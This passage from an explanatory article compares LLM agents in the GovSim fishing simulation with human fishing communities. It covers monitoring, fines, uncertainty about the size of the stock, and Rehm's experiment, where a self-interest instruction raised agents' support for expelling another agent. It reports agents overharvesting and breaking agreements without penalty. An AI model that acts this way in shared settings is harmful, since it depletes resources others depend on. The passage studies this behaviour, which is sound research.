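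The closest thing to expansion was in Rehm's experiment, where expelling one agent left more fish for the others. A sentence telling agents to follow their own interest raised support for expulsion by 13 percentage points. But Rehm had supplied the law, and the agents only had to vote on it.

### Compared with people

The collapses don't show that AI agents are worse at sharing than people are, because Piatti and colleagues compared models only with one another. They suggested adding human players as a next step. People have ruined plenty of real fisheries, but they have also kept some going for a long time. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities can sustain a shared resource when their members watch one another and punish repeat offenders more heavily.

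In GovSim, every agent learns exactly what the others caught, which is better monitoring than most fishing villages have, but an agent that breaks an agreement faces nothing worse than complaints. Rehm's agents could impose fines, and they seem to have done better in a full lake because they had such powers.

GovSim agents have a much easier task than real fishermen in one respect, because they always know how many tonnes of fish are in the lake and how fast the stock will grow back. A fleet owner has only an estimate, which may come from a survey that missed part of the sea. Laboratory studies of people, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also cite, have found that players take more when they don't know how large the resource is.
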